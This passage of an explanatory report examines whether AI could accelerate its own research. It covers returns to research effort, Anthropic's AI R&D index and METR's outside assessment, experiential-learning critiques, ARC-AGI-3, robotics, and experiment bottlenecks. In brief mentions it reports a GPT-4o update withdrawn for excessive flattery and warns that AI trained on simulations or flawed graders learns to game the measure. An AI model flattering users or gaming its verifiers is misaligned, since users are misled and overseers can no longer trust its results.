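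Some improvements hardly need experiments of this kind. A program can be rewritten to do the same calculation faster, and a computer can verify within minutes that the answer is the same. AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, discovered improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. But such gains can run out. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a piece of code uses a processor at 50% efficiency, no rewriting can make it more than twice as fast. They expect AI to produce "growth spurts" in the parts of model-building that are easy to check, followed by a slowdown when the remaining parts limit further progress.

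None of this shows that σ is above 1. But Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is based on research done when nobody had a thousand spare researchers to design tests that use less compute, so it may not predict well what would happen if somebody did.

### Would the loop feed itself?

Chan and colleagues argue that the existing evidence is consistent with an explosion. Their 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, who know the work firsthand but also have a stake in it. Much of their case rests on r, the returns to research effort. If AI did all the research, progress would speed up if r were above 1 and fade if it were below 1. Earlier work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, although the uncertainty range extends below 1 in two of them.

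Using the average of those estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling in the quality of AI software would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, the second would take about 3.4 and the third about 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, software would be improving more than ten times as fast as at the start.

For simplicity, this calculation leaves out any shortage of computing power or data, so it excludes the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu were trying to measure. It also uses records from years when computing grew very quickly, so some of the progress the estimates credit to researchers' ideas may have come from bigger computers. If so, r would be lower once computing stopped growing. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed and ask for more data.

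Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to speed itself up without any extra staff or computers. They multiply three numbers:

(return to research) × (extra research effort from more capable AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1

They set the first at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms both seem to have tripled each year. For the third they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI. The index has risen by roughly 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The loop therefore sustains itself if one extra point on the index raises research effort by more than about 15% (1/6.5).

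To see how close AI is to that threshold, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive. The company's models gained 16 points on the index over the same period. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4. They think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain, and labour is only part of research effort, so the true figure is probably lower still. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI became steadily more useful, so the latest points may have added much more than the early ones.

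Even if a loop passed the threshold, its gains might not carry over to the rest of science. AI could become much better at AI research, where it gets quick feedback, without improving as much at biology, where it would still lack data from slow experiments. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

### What the companies report

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI. On this scale, AI "collaborates" if it does large pieces of work under close human direction, and "leads" if it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and collaborated or led in more than 90%.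 Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

Anthropic produced these figures about itself, using Claude to assess Claude's own work. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude investigate how staff carried them out. Another copy of Claude then assigned the levels. The index also measures how much work AI does, not how much faster the company progresses. If Claude took over a quarter of the tasks but every project still had to wait for the same processors, the index would rise even though progress was no faster.

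Anthropic's own statements about its pace were more modest. In a report published in August, it put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible.

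An outside assessment in November by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a faster pace. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with access to internal data and interviews, and concluded that the company was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main measurement, a 1.9-fold rise in the rate at which Anthropic's models gained points on its version of the capabilities index, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

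That estimate depends on how the data are analysed and which models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up.

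METR also reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. This finding matters most for the dispute about σ, but outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster, and that many of METR's conclusions matched his own (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

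### Twelve times the productivity, twice the pace

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This figure, which comes from informal polls and interviews, is hard to reconcile with the company moving only twice as fast, unless something other than labour is scarce. With a = 0.5, twelvefold labour and unchanged computing power, the formula gives about five times the output if σ = 2, and 1.8 times if σ = 0.5. The second is closer to what METR measured. But the staff may have overestimated their gains, and work they did with a new model in October may not yet have improved the models that METR measured, so the gap is only weak evidence for a bottleneck.

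Estimates differ on how much faster the labour would have to become for overall progress to double. A staff note from METR (2026) guesses about 3.5 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about five times, and criticises a claim by Anthropic that implies about forty. In the formula, again with a = 0.5, labour would have to become 3.3 times faster if σ = 2 and four times faster if σ = 1. If σ = 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough. Much of the disagreement could therefore be about how well researchers can do without extra computing.

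A controlled trial would be better evidence than a survey, but AI's popularity has made one difficult to run. METR had been measuring how quickly software developers finished tasks with and without AI. In February, METR (2026) called its latest data unreliable, mainly because more developers were declining to take part rather than work without AI. Their absence probably makes AI look less useful than it is.

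### Engineering without answers

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of making a new model into engineering and research. AI has advanced most in engineering, which includes writing code and keeping the computers running. Nobody has shown comparable progress in research.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI systems the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The systems had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' authors judged the results and rejected both. A second model with different supporting software failed in the same ways.

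Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges had already answered the questions in their own way. Still, the companies did not choose these tasks or mark the results, which makes the test a useful check on their own figures. The AI systems could run experiments in these cases, but they seem to have lacked the ability to decide which ones would answer the question. McCandlish similarly says, in his account of METR's findings, that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

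A shortage of good judgement may not last as long as a shortage of experiments, because better models might overcome it without more processors. If they did, computing power would become the scarcer input, and σ would matter more than it does now.

### Chips, power and time

The worked example holds computing power fixed, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If σ were 0.5 and the companies' share of the chips stayed the same, the ceiling on research output would rise just as fast. Even the pessimistic case therefore allows rapid progress, though not progress far faster than the growth in computing power.

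That growth depends on physical work. People have to make the chips, construct the buildings and connect them to a power supply, and they can refuse to do any of these. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use software almost as soon as AI improves it, whereas new hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. AI might design better chips, but it would still have to wait for factories to make them. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's most extreme scenario, where AI fully designs its successors, only computing power limits the pace.

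A company with better models can earn more from them and buy more chips, which can ease the shortage. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that growth in computing may run into limits on power and capital. Spending on AI has grown much faster than the economy, and it cannot do so forever unless AI makes the economy grow faster.

Extra chips do not remove every wait either. A large training run can take three months or more, and a company that wants to learn from the finished model before starting the next one has to wait. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

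## Does AI lack experience of the real world?

An AI that could improve itself on a company's computers might still be a poor cook, nurse or chemist if those jobs require experience it can't get there. "Experience" covers at least three things: sensory input, acting and seeing the result, and practice at a particular job. A restaurant cook has seen, smelled and tasted food since childhood. She has burned onions and turned the heat down sooner the next time. She has also worked hundreds of busy evenings in a kitchen.

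| Kind of experience | What AI systems had by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sensory input | Huge amounts of text and images, some sound and video, hardly any touch, taste or smell |
| Acting and seeing the result | A great deal in software, little in the physical world |
| Practice at a particular job | A great deal in programming and mathematics, much less in most other work |

A gap in this table limits AI only at tasks that need the missing experience, and only if nothing else can substitute for that experience.

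### A four-year-old and the internet

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and used to be Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known critic of relying on language models. One of his arguments is a comparison of data, which Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* reports. A typical language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens of roughly three bytes each:

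20 × 10^12 tokens × 3 bytes = 6 × 10^13 bytes, or 60 terabytes

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the eyes send the brain two million bytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10^6 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes, or 115 terabytes

By this count, a small child has taken in nearly twice as much data as the model was trained on, though a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read the model's training text.

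But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, while one sentence in a textbook may summarise years of measurements. Children born blind miss nearly all of those 115 terabytes and still learn how objects behave, partly through touch. Visual data are also plentiful. People upload around 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or 16,000 hours in about half an hour. If AI lacked only sensory input, developers could supply much more of it.

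LeCun's deeper objection is to learning by predicting the next word. He argues in The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) that this works for predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, but that most information in the real world is much less predictable. For example, nobody could predict how every leaf on a tree will move in the next second. His company, AMI Labs, is therefore developing world models, which predict how a situation will change and how an action will affect it. His design, JEPA, turns each stretch of video into an internal summary and predicts the next summary instead of the next picture. The summaries can leave out details such as the movement of the leaves and keep the movement of a passing car.

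As evidence of the gap, LeCun points out that no robot can do what a ten-year-old does without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in hours. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only within set areas. The teenager has also spent about sixteen years watching things move before learning to drive, which fits LeCun's argument about learning from the physical world.

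LeCun's claim about invention has held up less well. In Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, he describes a language model as a system with a gigantic memory that does not invent new solutions. It's hard to attribute the proofs that OpenAI's model produced in the autumn of 2026 to memory. LeCun could answer that mathematics is one of the predictable areas, but then his argument applies to the physical world and not to intelligence in general.

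### Learning from consequences

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), think AI most needs to act and see what happens. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people can make an AI competent at many tasks but probably can't make it superhuman at many important ones. They expect future systems to learn mainly from their own interactions, over months or years instead of in short conversations.

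Silver and Sutton's argument depends on who or what scores the AI's attempts. Suppose an AI proposes a cake recipe. If an expert scores the recipe just by reading it, the AI learns to write recipes that the expert likes, and it can't discover a better one that the expert would dismiss. If people bake the cake and report how it tasted, the score depends on the cake. Silver and Sutton call this a grounded reward. It can come from people's reports or from a measurement, such as an exam result or the strength of a material.

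They also imagine an AI trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, which might have explained physical events by spirits living in things. They argue that people had to test such ideas against the world to get past them, and that an AI limited to repeating today's ideas would similarly fail to get past today's mistakes.

AI's record in mathematics supports Silver and Sutton. They cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by practising with a proof checker. But this experience was entirely digital, so it doesn't show that superhuman ability requires contact with the physical world. Silver and Sutton go too far when they write that systems trained mainly on human data "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". Don Swanson produced new knowledge by connecting two sets of medical papers,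 and an AI could do the same.

Silver and Sutton are optimistic about the approach, and Silver now has a financial stake in it. He left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly has about a billion dollars in initial funding, according to *Era of Experience* (2026). But they accept part of Kelly's argument. They note that a new drug would still need real-world trials, which may put "a natural brake" on how fast AI improves itself.

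### Learning an unfamiliar game

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of how well a system learns by acting. The system plays small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. It can press a few keys or select a cell, but nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win. It has to work out the rules by trial and error, then use them on harder levels. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowledge from the internet should help little.

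Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. The score for each level compares the AI's actions with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 30, the AI scores 11%. With 100 actions it would score 1%, though the test normally stops an AI long before that. An AI therefore can't do well by trying everything.

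When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% on another set-up, which preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. Much of Astra's difficulty on the standard set-up therefore came from losing track of what it had already learned.

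With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. It worked out the rules in its own compact notation and used them to plan its moves. In separate runs where it could write programs, it built models of some games and checked their predictions against what happened. This is a small-scale example of the claim in *Think Twice* that a better reasoner can learn more from fewer experiments. But the run cost about $315 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted.

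Developers may also have trained their models on similar puzzles once the format was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. It did well on a game with common rules, but worse than its predecessor on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. This result is for Opus 5, not Astra, and nobody outside the companies knows what either model was trained on.

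The games are also simpler than most of the world. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every game has a definite way to win. A chemist repeating a reaction may get a different yield because the air was damp, and may not know whether the project has a solution. ARC-AGI-3 shows that AI can learn some unfamiliar rules from very little interaction, but it's weaker evidence about learning when results are noisy, slow or expensive.

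### Robots in unfamiliar rooms

Robots give AI the physical contact that LeCun thinks it needs, and they now work better in unfamiliar places. In 2025, LeCun's team at Meta trained a world model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, and then on only 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. The system chose each action by predicting the results of several and picking the one whose predicted result was closest to a picture of the goal. Meta reported that in laboratories new to the system, robot arms picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts.

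This is good evidence that watching can remove much of the need for acting. But a household job has many steps. If each of ten steps succeeds 80% of the time, the whole job succeeds only 11% of the time. If the robot notices each failure and gets a second try, the figure rises to 66%, assuming that the tries are independent and that the first failure doesn't make a second try impossible, as breaking a plate would.

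The American start-up Physical Intelligence worked on longer tasks. Its π0.5 model, also from 2025, controlled wheeled robots that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. That data included about 400 hours of such robots doing housework in around 100 homes, and most of the other examples came from different robots or the web. Later that year, the company let a newer model learn from its own attempts and people's corrections. It reported that this more than doubled the speed of work on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failures.

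Both companies tested their own systems, and the tasks were still well within a ten-year-old's ability. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (October 2026) still listed reliability and long-term use among the field's challenges, and said that most of the work toward general physical ability remained to be done. Robots do improve with experience, but collecting it is slow because each real robot, unlike a simulated one, needs a body, a room and often a person to reset the objects.

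### Can skill come without practice?

Someone with good eyesight and capable hands can still be bad at a job without experience. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI would have to learn most jobs by doing them in the economy, slowly and at great expense. He therefore rejects the view that AI will automate AI research and then quickly become superhuman at everything else without leaving the data centre.

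He first argues that AI gets good at what it practises. As evidence, he points out that current models have uneven abilities and can pass a law exam without being able to do a lawyer's job. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training exercises for AI. An engineer there may spend a week on an exercise that corrects a single observed failure. Such work would hardly be worth paying for if general ability emerged by itself.

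But practice at one task often helps with another, and the dispute is about how much. In May 2026, Reed wrote that he had seen no convincing evidence that trial-and-error training improves models at tasks they didn't train on. Astra's results on unfamiliar games four months later are some evidence that it does, though they would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had published what the model trained on.

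Reed next argues that companies lack the data for most jobs. Programmers leave their actual work, code, on the internet. For most other work, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of someone doing it step by step. For example, a model could read every biography of a president without ever practising winning an election. As a small example, Reed says that Claude can write well about strategy in the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

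He calls this claim partly a guess, and how well it holds varies a lot between jobs. An accountant's spreadsheets and a lawyer's drafts are records of the work itself, but they are stored on private computers. An AI company might buy access to them or, as Reed suggests in a footnote, pay workers to wear cameras. Data on a surgeon's sense of touch or a diplomat's judgement of the mood in a room are harder to get, however much the company pays.

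A common reply is that AI could learn to need less data, as people do. Reed answers that if there are no relevant data at all, even a thousandfold improvement in efficiency achieves nothing. This is correct for an AI that stays in the data centre, but it doesn't show that the AI would learn slowly once it left. Suppose a person needs 1,000 sales calls to become good at selling, and an AI learns ten times less efficiently. The AI needs 10,000 calls, but a thousand copies could make ten each and pool the results within days. If it learned as efficiently as a person, each copy would need to make only one call. The calls are still deployment, as Reed says, but they wouldn't take long.

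Reed doubts that researchers could develop such a learner in isolation, because they would need varied real problems to test it on. Yet people learn to fly helicopters, which our ancestors never did, so a learner can be good at problems unlike the ones that shaped it. It is an open question how different the new problems can be for AI.

The remaining option is simulation. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An AI that improved itself using a simulated election might learn only how to win the simulation. He notes that on one well-known programming test, software maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept. This is an example of the flawed verifier problem from the discussion of mathematics, and it's probably the strongest part of his case.

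Reed adds that some data can't be simulated because they don't exist yet. Nobody knows exactly what customers will pay for a new product until somebody offers it to them. He takes this idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets reveal knowledge that no central planner has. The argument applies to new products and elections, but less well to flying a drone without crashing, because physics doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

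The negotiation game Diplomacy is a useful test of this step, because players have to predict and persuade one another. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero finished in the top tenth of players who entered more than one game in an online league. Training against itself in simulation helped greatly, but it also needed data from real people. Its developers included about 40,000 human games, with the players' messages, because programs that practise only with each other can settle on habits that people don't share.

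Reed doesn't think his argument rules out superintelligence, and he admits he would like the argument to be true. The argument supports expecting a delay in most jobs outside programming. The length of the delay depends on how much skill carries over between tasks and how many real attempts each job requires, but he doesn't estimate either.

### What a billion users teach

Deployment on the scale Reed has in mind may already have begun. More than a billion people use AI chatbots, and their conversations show developers what people ask for, which answers they reject and where a model goes wrong. When a programmer runs code written by a model, the model's developer may also learn whether it worked.

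Most conversations, though, don't include the outcome. Someone who asks how to handle a difficult meeting seldom comes back to say how it went. Many of the most informative jobs take place inside businesses, and the leading AI companies promise not to train on business customers' data by default.

Users' ratings can also train a model to behave badly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. In Silver and Sutton's distinction, such ratings are a judge's opinion rather than a result, so even a billion users can show a developer which answers they like without showing which answers worked.

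AI agents that do whole tasks could change this, because they see more of the consequences. An agent that runs an online shop finds out what sells. AI developers can also use their own models at work, and Reed accepts that this already helps them in programming and some legal and marketing work.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Some skills are never written down because the people who have them can't fully describe them. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall turns the handlebars to follow a curve. For a given tilt, the curve must be gentler at higher speeds. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it doesn't help a beginner stay upright.

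Scientists rely on tacit knowledge too. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. He found that none had succeeded using published descriptions alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built the laser.

An AI that has read every laboratory manual might therefore be unable to turn its knowledge into working experiments. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this worry in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial of whether AI could help untrained people acquire potentially dangerous laboratory skills. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks without human teaching. Everyone could use the internet, but only half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025.

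Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three tasks that formed a core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, this difference is almost no evidence of a real effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of them reached the intermediate stages. Combining the data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have helped noticeably or not at all, but a very large effect looks unlikely for these people and these models.

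Some of the details fit Polanyi's idea. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what hands should do. But on one task the models often gave wrong answers about matters that experts can write down, so part of the failure was ordinary error. And even without AI, many more novices than expected completed a task that the researchers had thought would depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

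Far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected, so the trial was too small to detect moderate effects. All the participants were novices, who may not notice a bad answer or know what to ask next, so the results don't show how much AI would help a trained biologist. The models were also well over a year old by late 2026, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

The trial also measured how well AI could teach beginners, which an AI directing an experiment wouldn't need to do. It could instruct technicians who already have the manual skills, or send instructions to an automated laboratory. Tacit knowledge would then limit the AI mainly in work so new that nobody had the skill yet, where people would also have to learn by trial and error.

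## How much would waiting for experiments slow a faster thinker?

An AI that directs skilled technicians still has to wait for their results. Thinking faster shortens only the thinking part of a project, so the gain depends on how large that part is.

### The part that stays slow

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the gain from speeding up one part of a job:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

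Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part being improved, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes.

*If Anyone Builds It* illustrates the problem with a three-hour shopping trip: two hours travelling there and back on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, so the whole trip takes 72 minutes and is only 2.5 times faster. Even instant travel would leave the hour in the shop, so the trip can never be more than three times faster.

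In research, AI speeds up the thinking, and the experiments are like the hour in the shop:

| Share of the project spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

Covid vaccines are close to the bottom row. The American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days after the virus's genetic sequence was published in January 2020. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and US regulators authorised the vaccine in December. A faster designer would have saved almost no time. But Moderna could only work that quickly because of years of earlier research on such vaccines, which better thinking might have shortened.

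The law also treats the amount of waiting as fixed, which is the assumption that *If Anyone Builds It* disputes.

### Ways to wait less

*If Anyone Builds It* accepts that experiments would limit a fast-thinking AI, but argues that the AI would notice the waiting and work to reduce it. Like *Think Twice*, it suggests faster tests, many tests at once (even if each is less reliable), and experiments that answer several questions. The AI could also look for the answer in old data, build better instruments, or skip the test by designing something that works whichever of its best guesses is true.

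Combining several questions in one experiment can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 samples contains a useful enzyme. Instead of testing them one by one, a researcher could number them from 0 to 1,023 in ten-digit binary and prepare ten mixtures. The first mixture contains a drop of every sample whose first digit is 1, the second a drop of every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each mixture's result gives one digit of the right sample's number, 1 if the test is positive and 0 if it is negative. Ten tests, all run on the same day, replace about a thousand. The method fails if mixing dilutes the enzyme too much to detect, and it needs more mixtures if several samples might contain the enzyme.

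*If Anyone Builds It* cites GPS satellites as an example of a design that works whichever answer is right, and describes them as having two clocks, one corrected for relativity and one not. In fact, a test satellite launched in 1977 had a clock with a correction that engineers could switch on from the ground. They ran it uncorrected for about twenty days, found that it gained time almost exactly as Einstein's theory predicts, and switched the correction on. The example still works, because the engineers didn't have to settle the question before the launch, but they had only two possibilities to prepare for. A chemist who doesn't know which of a thousand proteins causes a disease can't make a drug that works in every case.

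*If Anyone Builds It* also points to the Human Genome Project, which it says people expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but which finished two years early and $300 million under budget. These figures are about right. The project ran from 1990 to 2003 and cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. The 2003 version was missing about 8% of the genome, which other researchers finished sequencing in 2022.

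*If Anyone Builds It* is less accurate when it says that most of the genome was mapped in the final two years. Coverage rose from roughly 10% to more than 90% in about fifteen months in 1999 and 2000, so laboratories with more and better machines did most of the reading in about a tenth of the project's length. This burst supports the argument better than the early finish does, since taking 13 years instead of 15 is only 15% faster. But a genome is unusually suitable for this because laboratories can cut it into pieces and read them all at once, which they can't do with a patient's five-year recovery.

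### Drugs, ageing and materials

How much these methods help depends on the experiment. The table gives a rough judgement for three kinds:

| Way to save time | Clinical trial | Ageing study | Materials test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse old data | A little | A lot | A lot |
| Find a faster test | Sometimes | Not yet | Often |
| Run tests in parallel | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Combine several questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
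| Build better instruments | A little | Perhaps a lot | Yes |
| Design for every possibility | Rarely | Rarely | Often |

In a clinical trial, old data can help researchers choose a drug and a dose, but can't show what a new drug does to patients. Testing several treatments in one trial can work well. The British RECOVERY trial did this for Covid from March 2020, and within about a hundred days it showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. It was quick partly because its main outcome was death within 28 days. Extra hospitals would not have shortened that 28-day wait, and for a slow disease the equivalent wait is years.

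Researchers can sometimes measure an early sign instead of waiting for the final outcome. The amount of HIV in a patient's blood proved a good enough guide to speed up trials of HIV drugs. But in the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting fewer deaths. A trial reported in 1989 found that patients who took either of two such drugs died more often than those who took a placebo, even though the drugs had suppressed their irregular heartbeats.

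Studies of ageing have the longest waits, since a mouse lives for two or three years and a person for decades. But old data are unusually valuable here. Some laboratories have stored blood from people whose later health is on record, and an AI could search it for a chemical marker that predicts how long people live. A drug that changes the marker might not slow ageing, however, and only a long trial could show whether it does. One such trial might make later ones much faster, but the heart drugs show the danger of trusting a marker too soon.

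Materials are the easiest of the three. A technician can measure many properties in an afternoon, and a laboratory can prepare hundreds of samples together. Durability takes longer to test, but heat can speed it up. Many chemical reactions run about twice as fast for every 10 °C of warming. At that rate, a sample kept 50 °C hotter than usual ages about 32 times faster, so ten years of wear takes about four months. This works only if the heat doesn't cause damage that normal use wouldn't. Engineers can also allow for what they don't know by making a beam thicker than they think necessary.

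### Choosing better experiments

Luuk, who divided the routes to a fast catastrophe into digital and physical ones, also built a mathematical model of how intelligence speeds up discovery. A researcher in the model faces a pool of hypotheses, of which a share r are productive, meaning that testing one leads to an advance. Intelligence is the number β. With probability β the researcher picks the best productive hypothesis, and otherwise picks at random and succeeds with probability r. The chance of a productive choice is therefore β + (1 − β)r, and the speed of researcher 1 relative to researcher 2 is

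[β₁ + (1 − β₁)r] / [β₂ + (1 − β₂)r]

Luuk gives a superintelligence a β of 0.9 and an ordinary researcher 0.1:

| Productive share r | Superintelligence chooses well | Ordinary researcher chooses well | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 95% | 55% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 91% | 19% | 4.8 |
| 1% | 90.1% | 10.9% | 8.3 |
| Close to 0 | 90% | 10% | 9 |

Intelligence thus helps most when good ideas are rare, but in this comparison the gain never exceeds nine times.

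Luuk then ran simulations with 100 real hypotheses, some of which the researcher could test only after confirming others, mixed with 900 that could never help. A test took 1 unit of time in the digital version and 100 in the physical one. The average times to find everything were:

| | Perfect chooser (β = 1) | Superintelligence (β = 0.9) | Ordinary researcher (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 9.4 | 10.5 | 90.3 |
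| Physical | 902 | 979 | 8,753 |

The superintelligence is nearly nine times faster than the ordinary researcher in both versions. But the physical work takes even a perfect chooser about a hundred times as long as the digital work, mostly because Luuk made each physical test a hundred times as long. The perfect chooser needs about nine tests either way, which would take nine months at a month per test but would fit within the two weeks that Luuk counts as fast at a day per test. The result depends on how long real tests take, which we can't learn from the model.

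A large advantage over people does not guarantee rapid progress. In two easier simulations, the researcher already knew 70% of the facts. With no useless hypotheses, the superintelligence took 12 steps and the ordinary researcher 22. With three useless hypotheses for every real one, the superintelligence took 13 steps and the ordinary researcher 98. The superintelligence's advantage grew from 1.8 times to 7.5 times, but only because the ordinary researcher got slower.

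The ceiling of nine is less informative because it is 0.9 divided by 0.1, and Luuk chose both numbers. When he compared the superintelligence with a searcher that chose almost at random, the ceiling was 1,000 and the measured advantage in the physical version was 82. Nobody has measured β for human scientists. In his model, the most anyone could gain by choosing tests perfectly is 1 divided by the share of people's tests that succeed. The limit is tenfold if one human experiment in ten leads to an advance, and a thousandfold if one in a thousand does.

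The model also assumes that a test takes the same time however intelligent the researcher is. Luuk calls this the model's "strongest structural commitment", and argues that a new method of testing would need slow tests before anyone could trust it. But it would need those slow tests only once, and every later test could be faster. He admits that the simulation leaves this possibility out.

The model also excludes tests that answer several questions at once. Luuk argues that such tests would reduce the number of experiments only by a constant factor, which his ceiling already covers. But the ceiling compares two researchers who both test one hypothesis at a time. In the enzyme example, ten mixtures settle 1,024 hypotheses in one round, which a researcher following Luuk's rules couldn't do however well they chose what to test. His answer to parallel testing is stronger, because running tests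 in parallel can't shorten a slow test or a chain of tests that depend on one another.

Since the model counts only the time tests take, it can be combined with Amdahl's law. Suppose a human team needs 100 tests in a row, each with one week of planning and three weeks of waiting, or 400 weeks in all. An AI that plans instantly and chooses tests 4.8 times as well needs about 21 tests and 63 weeks, which makes it about six times faster. If it can also halve the length of each test, it is about 13 times faster. Several moderate improvements can combine into a large one, even though the AI still spends all its time waiting.

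### Ten times faster biology

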